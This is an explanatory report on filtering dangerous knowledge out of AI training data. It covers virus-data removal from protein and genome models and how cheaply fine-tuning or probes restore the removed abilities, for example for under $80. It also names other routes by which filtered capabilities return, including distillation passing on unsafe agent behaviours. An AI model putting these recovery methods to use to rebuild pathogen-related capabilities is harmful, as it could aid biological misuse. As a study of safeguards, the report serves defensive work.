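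Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. They added random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, partly erasing what it had learned, and then trained the copy to imitate the original. They report that this made unlearning more robust on the WMDP test of weapons-related knowledge as well. The approach makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, and so only needs to add the unlearning step.

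The table compares the methods. The recovery figures come from different subjects and attacks, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Method | Largest model | Effect on useful abilities | Resistance to fine-tuning | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | 1.8 billion parameters | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much text as unlearning | Dangerous passages are scattered through useful documents |
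| Loss masking | 1.8 billion | Slight loss in biology | 3 times as much text as unlearning | The developer wants to keep sentences intact |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | 5% compute penalty in general, 38% in related subjects | 7 times as much text as unlearning | The filter misses a lot of dangerous text |
| Modular pretraining | 5 billion | Small | Similar to filtering in a small attack | The developer wants several versions, or many labels are missing |
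| Distillation after unlearning | Tested on WMDP | Depends on the teacher and the training budget | Better than unlearning alone | The developer already plans to distil a model |

### One model with two versions

A developer who deletes a virology module can't truthfully say that the model never learned virology. The full model learned it, and the general weights did too, to some extent. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method by describing those weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment they learned from about half of the virology batches.

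This history may not matter much to someone who downloads the reduced version. If the knowledge is gone and is as hard to restore as it would be after filtering, the reduced model helps them no more than a filtered one would. The developer could honestly promise that the released weights lack the capability, if tests support this.

The difference between the two methods matters more for what the developer keeps. If one model serves everyone and the company switches modules on for trusted users, anyone who steals the weights gets the modules too. A configuration error could also give the wrong customer access, and the company could later change its policy and release the full version. Filtering removes these risks as long as the company doesn't train a second, unfiltered model.

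O'Brien suggested adding the subject to a copy of a filtered model, so that the general version never learns it. Roland and colleagues tested something similar. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then used a technique called LoRA to train a small add-on for each sensitive subject. This method matched modular pretraining in the main experiment and also took about as much compute as one training run. The general model was never trained on text labelled as sensitive, and the company could store the add-ons separately. Modular pretraining did better when users needed several subjects at once or when half the labels were missing. The add-ons seem the better choice for a company that wants to keep a strict promise about its general model, at least when its labels are good.

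Add-ons may not work as well when there is more to learn. Roland and colleagues note that their small amounts of specialist text favoured add-ons, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining can be less effective than including it from the start. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about retraining a filtered model for trusted users. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, they expect a developer could put the missing material back fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

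Removable weights have a similar problem, because making the trusted version of the model more useful also left more biology in the public version. In the standard form of selective gradient masking, even the full model, which trusted users would get, had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it would have been little use to a biologist. Shilov and colleagues reduced that penalty to 30% by loosening the masking. But after they deleted the removable weights to make the public version, its penalty was 88%, compared with 99% for the standard form.

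A student distilled from random weights comes closer to never having learned the subject, since it learns only from the outputs of a teacher that suppresses that knowledge. UNDO takes less compute but starts from a damaged copy of a model that did learn the subject, so a developer who uses it can claim to have removed the knowledge but not to have prevented the model from learning it.

None of the modular pretraining experiments included the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

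## Models trained on genes and proteins

The filtering experiments described so far used models that learn from human language. Biological sequence models learn from proteins or DNA written as strings of letters. Each letter stands for one amino acid in a protein, of which there are 20 standard kinds, or one of the four kinds of nucleotide in DNA. Public databases hold tens of millions of these sequences, and a neural network can learn from them much as a language model learns from text.

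ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden amino acids in each protein from the remaining ones. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a sequence.

A model that has learned which amino acids usually appear in a given place can also judge a mutation it has never seen:

mutation score = log(probability of the new amino acid) − log(probability of the original one)

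A very low score suggests that the mutation would damage the protein. Biologists also use sequence models to design new proteins and genomes. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. The worry is that a model with the same skill at human viruses could help somebody make a human virus more dangerous.

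### Why developers leave out viruses

In a 2026 survey, the research organisation Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 AI models for biology, nearly all released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the largest training runs for specialised models used about a hundredth as much computing as a leading language model. Universities build most of them, and progress seems to depend more on good data than on computing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build.

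Maiwald and colleagues write that developers typically release such models with open weights, but Epoch AI found open weights for only 23% of the models it counted, although 58% come with the code to run them and 46% with their training data. The open models have an outsized influence because other scientists build on them. Epoch AI found 253 models fine-tuned from existing ones, 58 of them from ESM-2.

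Developers of open sequence models have few ways to prevent misuse other than filtering the training data. Users give these models sequences rather than requests in words, so refusal training is of little use, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete a classifier that screens its outputs. Filtering is also easier than for text because databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses without training a classifier to find them.

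*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "de facto mitigation of choice". That is true of the best-known open models, but most models in the field have no safeguard. Epoch AI found safeguards in 3.2% of the models it surveyed, and in only 1.4% after setting aside leading general-purpose language models. Its percentages imply that about 17 specialised models had a safeguard, of which about six filtered their training data and about 11 used some kind of post-training.

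Many of the other models may pose little risk, but their developers have seldom checked. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, according to Righetti and colleagues. Epoch AI found reports of such tests for 2.3% of models, and most of those models were general-purpose language models.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

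ESM3-open is the openly released version of the protein model ESM3. Its developers removed from its training data sequences unique to viruses, along with any sequences, viral or not, from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Their aim, as quoted by Black and colleagues, was "to reduce the capability of ESM3-open on these sequences". The filtered model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

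Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They wanted to make sure the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which is partly why scientists could use the model to design new ones. In the developers' own tests, Evo 2 did poorly on proteins from human viruses.

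Both teams stated their exclusions more precisely than most developers of language models do. But Evo 2's low score on human viruses doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the model might have done badly on them anyway. Measuring the filter's effect would require training the same model with and without the viruses.

### The ESM-2 experiment

Maiwald and colleagues did this for ESM-2 in a study published in October 2026. Seven of the twelve authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million proteins. Besides an unfiltered model at each size, they trained others with progressively wider exclusions:

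| Tier | What the team removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Each tier includes everything in the narrower ones. The team also defined two even narrower groups, pathogens on official biosecurity control lists and influenza A, but used them only for testing. Their budget allowed them to train only the unfiltered model and the tier 0 and tier 1 models at 3 billion parameters.

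They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Filling in blanks:** the model predicts hidden amino acids in proteins it did not train on. The error is the average of −log(probability given to the correct amino acid).
- **Predicting the effects of mutations:** the team compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.
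- **Predicting contacts:** a simple statistical model uses the protein model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

The table shows how removing all viral proteins (tier 1) changed performance on viruses.

| Parameters | Increase in error when filling in blanks | Change in correlation for mutations | Change in precision for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
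| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

An increase of 0.173 means the model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on a typical guess. At tier 0, the largest model's increase was about 0.26, or 23% less probability. The effect on mutations was statistically clear only for the two largest models.

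Filtering had more effect on larger models because it removed most of the improvement on viral mutations that came with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For non-viral mutations, it rose by almost exactly the same amount in both. Larger filtered models therefore still did better on viral mutations than smaller ones, and Roland and colleagues found the same pattern when they deleted subjects from language models.

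The filter did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins. The error changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and contact prediction improved slightly at three of the five sizes. Text filters usually do some harm to neighbouring subjects, but a model apparently learns little from viral proteins that it needs for other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. They also trained for less than a third as long as ESM-2's developers did. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

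### Mostly an effect on retroviruses

The averages hide large differences between viruses. At 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins increased the error by 0.361 for human viruses that are not on the control lists. The increase was only 0.070 for listed pathogens other than influenza A and 0.008 for influenza A.

Most of this comes from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total increase in error among families with enough test sequences to measure. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse.

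The unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other virus family, so filtering could reduce performance most on retroviruses. They were already weak on most listed pathogens, so the average makes the result look more reassuring than it is. This filter would have done little for a developer who wanted to keep a model from learning about listed pathogens, although it might do more with a model that was better at those pathogens.

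Wider filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but had only about 1.6 times the effect. Performance fell mostly on the virus families that the team had removed, so excluding one family probably won't make a model much worse at others.

### Recovery for under $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and measured how much computing each needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. On average, filtered models of every size caught up on the fill-in-the-blank and mutation tests.

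Recovering the ability to fill in blanks cost the most for the 3-billion-parameter model, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The same calculation gives about $14 to $15 for the 650-million-parameter model, $1 to $1.50 for the 150-million-parameter model, and a few cents for the smallest. Recovering the ability to make predictions about mutations cost less than half as much.

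These prices cover only rented computing, at $4 per chip-hour with the chip running at about a third of its maximum speed. They exclude failed attempts, the time of someone who knows how to train a model, and the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think the last exclusion is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is already public. Fine-tuning also made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viruses.

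Larger models take more computing to fine-tune, partly because they need more for each token, which here is a single amino acid. The 3-billion-parameter model needs about four times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Larger models also start further behind. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer tokens because they improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but the wider starting gap outweighed this.

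The evidence for that second cause is weaker for the largest model. Going by the paper's figures, recovery took about 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens with 150 million parameters, about 1 billion tokens with 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens with 3 billion. The last range is wide because the team tested the largest model at only four points. The rise in cost between the last two models may therefore come entirely from the extra computing per token. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but a small laboratory could afford even a hundred times $80.

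The filtered model also regained some of its ability without any viral data. When the team trained the largest tier 0 model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, the model closed 63% of the original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead. Filtering out viral sequences therefore can't remove everything that helps with viruses, because some of what makes a protein work is common to all organisms.

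### Tests on Evo 2

Two groups had already tried to restore Evo 2's missing knowledge, using the 7-billion-parameter version. Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and another, for comparison, on bacteriophages. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. DNA has four nucleotides, so a model that had learned nothing would score about 4.

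On 12 held-out human viruses, Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83 before fine-tuning, close to the 4 expected from random guessing among four nucleotides. Fine-tuning on human viruses lowered this to 3.55, and fine-tuning on bacteriophages lowered it to 3.73. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes it had trained on, the model reached 2.16, but some of that improvement may be memorisation.

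Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen mutation of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the bacteriophage version did no better than guessing. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, while EVEscape, an existing tool built for this purpose, scored 0.8.

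These figures are from November 2025, before the team revised the paper in March 2026. They may understate what is possible, because the team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once from a million nucleotides to about 4,000. The team also tested only the model's predictions, not the sequences it could generate.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. These tests measure how well a model predicts the genomes of human viruses, the effects of mutations in them, and how deadly different influenza strains are to mice.

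Fine-tuning quickly restored Evo 2's ability to predict genomes, but only for close relatives of the species it was fine-tuned on. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on most of the species in a genus, then tested it on a species they had left out. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one H100 chip, it predicted that species' genome about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Progress was much slower when they left out a whole genus. In one virus family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps and remained above the level for harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

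On mutations, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the unfiltered ESM-2's. The fine-tuning took about 29 chip-hours, or roughly $115 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume.

Wei and colleagues then tried linear probes, which leave the model's weights unchanged. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to a few examples, that predicts a measurement from a model's internal activity. Probes on the original Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.159 for mutations, almost the same as fine-tuning, and 0.46 for how deadly influenza strains are to mice.

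Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post about the same research, take this to mean that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". The control experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers fitted the same probes to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on influenza, so Llama got more than half of Evo 2's score on both. Much of the result therefore seems to come from the examples used to fit the probes. Evo 2's advantage is real, but it could come from general knowledge of genetics as easily as from knowledge of viruses that the filter failed to keep out.

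The recovered abilities were modest. Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the correlation for mutations "far too low for reliable malicious use". Righetti and colleagues think the risk from Evo 2 is most likely low even after fine-tuning, because other public models already do better at these tasks. They worry more about how easy the process has become. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, broadly repeated Black's result in a weekend with an AI coding agent, for about $760.

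### Why filtering looks weaker here than in language models

ESM-2 recovered more completely than the language models of O'Brien and colleagues, which still performed worse than their unfiltered version after a long attack. Computing costs don't explain the gap, since Maiwald and colleagues estimated that both attacks cost less than $100, but several other differences between the experiments might.

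The most important difference is probably the data. Maiwald and colleagues gave their models back every viral protein that the main filter had removed. These proteins are public, labelled and in the right form for training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used far fewer documents than their filter had removed, and someone who wanted to restore the rest would have to find the relevant documents among many harmless ones.

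In the protein attack, the largest model also needed about three to four times as many tokens to recover as O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attack, though a single amino acid carries less information than a piece of a word.

The tests differ as well. The fine-tuning directly trained the skill that the main test measured, as it did with Glarou and Jaggi's medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because predictions about mutations recovered sooner than filling in blanks did, even though the fine-tuning didn't directly train those predictions.

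A filtered model can also catch up more easily when the unfiltered model isn't very good. ESM-2 does worse on viruses than other protein models, so a filtered version needs to improve less to match it. Size may matter too, since the protein models had at most 3 billion parameters and O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion. Evo 2 is about as large, but it has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so we can't tell from its results whether size matters.

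The two sets of results on biological models can't be compared directly. When Wei and colleagues averaged correlations for mutations, they ignored the minus signs, so a model that ranked mutations backwards could still score well. Maiwald and colleagues kept the signs, so a correlation of 0.16 in their study doesn't mean the same as 0.16 in the other.

### Scores and the ability to cause harm

None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the tests' scores to biological risk for this class of model. A large gain on one test can also come with only a small gain on another. In Wei and colleagues' influenza experiment, fine-tuning Evo 2 made it much better at predicting influenza genomes within 100 training steps, but the probes' predictions of how deadly a strain is improved by only about 5% at best.

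Black and colleagues doubt that perplexity is a good guide to danger. A model that usually predicts viral DNA badly but occasionally produces a workable new design might be more worrying than one that predicts accurately but only imitates known viruses. A malicious user can also tolerate more failures than a company developing a vaccine, so a poor average score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

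A computer design is also far from being a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that somebody has to turn the design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it. Each stage takes skill and gives others a chance to intervene. The recovery experiments show that undoing filtering takes few resources in the models tested, but not that doing so makes anyone dangerous.

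### Controlling the data or the model as well

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone doesn't make an open protein model safe, and that developers or governments may also need to control access to the model or the data.

Their results give some support to controlling the data. The models needed sequences from a virus family to predict it well, and did not readily generalise from other families. Wei and colleagues' slow progress across genera also gives some support. But graded access levels, such as those proposed for new pathogen data, would also have to cover close relatives, because Evo 2 quickly learned an excluded species from others in its genus.

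Everything the attackers used in these experiments was already public, so controls on new data wouldn't have stopped them. Righetti and colleagues are also unsure whether models need new pathogen data to gain harmful abilities. If models don't need it, restricting future datasets will achieve less.

A developer could instead keep the weights private and let only vetted scientists use the model. Righetti and colleagues recommend this for powerful models with dangerous uses, along with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. In the UK, Google DeepMind will seek to provide trusted access to its specialised science models as part of its work with the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times. Vetted access would also let vaccine researchers use a model trained on data about viruses, which filtering would remove from an open model's training set. But other scientists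 could no longer freely inspect the model or build on it, as many have done with ESM-2.

Neither filtering nor access controls can recall models that are already public. Anyone can still download the original ESM-2, which was trained on data that included viral proteins, so an attacker who wanted its abilities would have no reason to spend $80 restoring them to a filtered copy. Filtering or restricting a new model makes the most difference when that model would be better at virus-related tasks than anything already available.

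## How a capability can return after filtered pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which the developer then trains further, connects to tools and perhaps lets customers modify. A capability missing from the base model can enter at any of these steps, sometimes unintentionally.

Leaks through a pretraining filter are easy to see in models trained on old text, because a fact from after the cutoff is easy to recognise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The filter missed some later material, as can happen when a document carries the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. The model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and listed laws he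 had signed. These leaks came from pretraining, and later stages of training brought in more from the modern world.

### Specialist text in mid-training

Mid-training data needs to be filtered too. When O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the mid-training documents.

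If the flagged documents were of average length, they contained 2.02% of the 50 billion mid-training tokens, or about 1 billion. That is roughly three times as many as the team later used in its fine-tuning attack. Some of the flagged documents were harmless, but a developer who filtered only the pretraining data could still teach the model more about the subject during mid-training than an attacker would.

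O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both pretraining and mid-training, using either a strict or a looser filter at each stage. The models' scores on hazardous biology differed little across the four combinations. Since none left mid-training unfiltered, these results don't show how much of the capability doing so would restore.

### Text written by an unfiltered model

Developers also train models on synthetic text written by another model. If that model learned virology, it can put virology into a textbook chapter or a set of practice questions, even when the documents it was given to work from contain none.

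Levine and colleagues ran into this problem even when they used models only to transcribe scanned pages. Older transcription software made many errors, and a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Modern AI transcription was more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts. The team is now building its own transcription system for historical documents.

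A developer can filter synthetic text along with the rest of the training data, or generate it with a model that was trained on filtered data. The second option is safer if the filter misses some dangerous material, but such a model may write worse text on related subjects.

### Learning from an unfiltered teacher

In distillation, a teacher model trained on unfiltered data can pass on knowledge of virology to its student by answering questions about it. Some recent experiments suggest that a teacher can also pass things on through text about unrelated subjects.

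In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained student models on the teachers' answers to general instructions, or on number sequences the teachers had written. The students' average score on GPQA's hardest questions rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the answers, and to 29.4% after training on the number sequences.

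Much of the second gain may have nothing to do with science. The smallest student's score rose by 3.5 percentage points with number sequences from the specially trained teacher, and by 2.0 points with sequences from a teacher without special training. The difference is three questions out of 198. With ordinary answers instead of numbers, the difference was ten questions. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the difference with numbers was larger, at 8.9 points, partly because numbers from the teacher without special training lowered the student's score.

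The student models had also gone through ordinary pretraining, which probably included the relevant science. Distillation may have helped them use it. To show that unrelated text can transfer knowledge of a subject the student lacks, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a student that had never been trained on that subject.

There is better evidence that tendencies can spread this way, an effect called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love owls and have it write number sequences. They delete any that refer to owls and train a student model on the rest. The student can then come to prefer owls too. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal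 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), but it can also occur between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. If a developer pretrained a filtered student and an unfiltered teacher separately, the two would not share a starting point, which should offer some protection.

A student model can inherit harmful tendencies from its teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students of an unsafe teacher behaved unsafely 34 percentage points more often in one setting, and 20 points more often than a control in another, even though the training data was filtered. Results varied a lot between training runs. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about synthetic records of AI agents at work, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026)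 warns that filtering by meaning may not control which traits a student inherits. These studies matter most for promises about a model's behaviour, but they are also a reason to keep track of which models taught the released one when the promise is about its knowledge.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained two teacher models for Beam from the same pretrained model, one with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other for safety, and combined them through distillation. The safety filters it describes apply to the pretraining data, so a promise based on them would not cover what either teacher learned afterwards.

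A developer can also distill from a teacher that has undergone unlearning. Lee and colleagues did this with a teacher trained to suppress Korean, even though half the distillation text was Korean. The approach could therefore help a developer who cannot find every dangerous document, as long as the teacher suppresses the subject consistently.

### Rewards for solving problems

It is harder to assess whether reinforcement learning on general problems can restore a filtered capability. A reward indicates whether an answer was good, which provides very little information about a particular virus. The model also has to produce a correct answer occasionally before training can reinforce it. Rewards alone are therefore unlikely to teach a model rare facts it has never seen.

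They can improve skills such as planning and checking one's work. If a dangerous capability consists mostly of such skills, as Anthropic believes hacking does, filtering the pretraining data will do little to prevent it. Filtering should do more against a biological capability that depends on both facts and skills, but the model might still become better at using whatever biology it knows. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of this on a filtered model.

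Facts filtered out of pretraining can also return through reinforcement learning. A practice task may include a scientific paper, or the model may search the web while solving the task. Another model may grade the answers and reward those that match facts from its own training data.

Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of this stage by first teaching their model to follow instructions using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and trained it on artificial conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version of the model wrote in the style of modern web lists. The team hopes to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

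Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, applied their cutoff more strictly in post-training. When they taught the model to follow instructions, they limited its example answers to words from the historical source documents. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knew and whether it kept to the cutoff. Restricting vocabulary suits history better than biology, since someone can describe a dangerous method in ordinary laboratory terms. But a developer could apply the same principle by filtering the example answers, practice tasks and search results, and by using a judge that lacks knowledge of the subject.

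### Customers who fine-tune the model

A customer with no bad intent can restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject. A vaccine company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own virology papers is doing much the same thing as O'Brien and colleagues did in their attack. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models, so most customers' data probably poses little risk.

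A company that hosts the model can run customers' fine-tuning data through its pretraining filter and test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. It could also allow vetted laboratories to teach the model virology, and it could keep those versions separate. The developer of an open-weight model can put conditions in the licence but can't see what people do with their copies.

### Inferring the missing facts

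Even if no document about the dangerous subject gets through the filter, a model might work out some of the missing information. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

In one experiment, researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distance and direction between these cities and known ones. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added small errors to the distances. No single statement identified a coded city, but together the statements contained enough information to locate it.

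When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, which the fine-tuning data never mentioned. It answered without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

The other four tasks gave mixed results:

- **Functions:** after seeing individual inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write a definition of a simple function such as x + 14, but it struggled with more complicated ones.
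- **Coins:** the models had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. Their answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability.
- **Hidden values:** from sums of several unknown ones and zeros, which showed only whether each total was odd or even, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.
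- **Mixed functions:** when two unnamed functions produced the data, the model identified them better than chance but still poorly.

GPT-4 did better than the other model on all four tasks where the team tried both. This suggests that the ability grows as models improve, although the two models may have differed in more than size.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. The training data in their experiments consisted almost entirely of clues to a few hidden facts, and most of those facts had a label that tied the clues together. In a pretraining dataset, clues to a laboratory method would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

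Later research has mostly been about how models behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites models that learned to make risky choices and then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and began acting as though it lived in that century. Neither example shows a model inferring a scientific fact that a filter removed. The protein experiments come closer to showing this, because a filtered model regained some of its ability with viruses after training on mutations in non-viral proteins.

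Models trained on old text could provide a better test. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether such a model can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They would first have to rule out leaks, since a model that describes the helicopter may have read about it. A developer faces the same problem when a filtered model produces information the filter was meant to keep out, because the model may have read it or inferred it. A better filter can fix a leak, but to prevent inference the developer would also have to remove some of the harmless information the model could infer it from.

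### Combining two concepts in an image

Image models can also combine things they learned from separate pictures, which is why the Thorn principles address training data that contains both depictions of children and adult sexual content. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, calls this combining "concept fusion" and lists preventing it as an open problem.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing one of the two concepts prevents the combination. They removed pictures of children from the training data and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy combination, for legal and ethical reasons.

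They tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in pictures. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on the filtered data and counted how many attempts a user would need to get the combination. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Because users can try repeatedly, a filter that makes most attempts fail may still offer little protection. If only one attempt in five worked, 12 attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one success. In the experiment, users needed at most 12 attempts to be very likely to succeed with a filtered model. The filter had some effect, since the children in the images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But fine-tuning removed most of the protection and could restore the missing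 concept even after perfect filtering.

The filter also made the models worse at producing lawful images. They had more trouble depicting playgrounds and, when asked for a "woman" or "mother", young women. An earlier team had removed all pictures of people from its training data and could no longer get its model to produce them, but few customers would want a model that can't depict people.

The experiment used an older image-model design and a proxy that may be easier to produce than the real target, so the number of attempts may not apply to current products. Creţu and colleagues also reused two components that others had trained, as is common, including the one that interprets the user's words. Those components can bring in concepts from unfiltered data even when a developer filters its own data carefully.

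### Search tools and long inputs

A user can also supply the missing material after all training has ended. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about a paper when given its abstract. A model with a search tool can find such papers itself, and one that accepts long inputs can read many at once.

O'Brien and colleagues counter that an attacker could use the search tool directly. This is convincing for their own test, in which each answer appeared in a single abstract, but less so when a person doesn't know what to search for, can't tell which papers to trust, or lacks the skill to carry out the work.

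Current AI agents can help with all of these. The engineer who broadly repeated the experiment on Evo 2 in a weekend had no background in biology. A search engine could have found the public materials, but the coding agent also helped the engineer use them. In hacking, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack, which requires far more than looking up information. The counterargument therefore no longer holds for capable agents in general. But neither case appears to have involved a model with the subject filtered out of its training data, so the counterargument could still hold for filtered models.

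A programming test by Levine and colleagues gives some idea of how much a model's ignorance matters. They gave Python problems to models trained on pre-1931 text, included other Python functions in the input as examples, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. One model turned a function for encoding messages into a function for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Results improved slowly but steadily with model size.

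Someone who wanted a working program would have gained almost nothing from these models. But a model without dangerous virology would have far more background in virology than a model from 1930 has in computing. It would still have learned general biology, statistics and how to read a paper. If capable, it could probably learn a good deal from the right sources, though it might miss an error or omission that an unfiltered model would catch.

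Researchers could settle this by giving people the same harmless proxy task with a search tool alone, with a filtered agent, and with an unfiltered one. They do not appear to have published such a comparison for current agents. Until they do, a developer shouldn't assume that a filtered model with web access is as safe as one without it.

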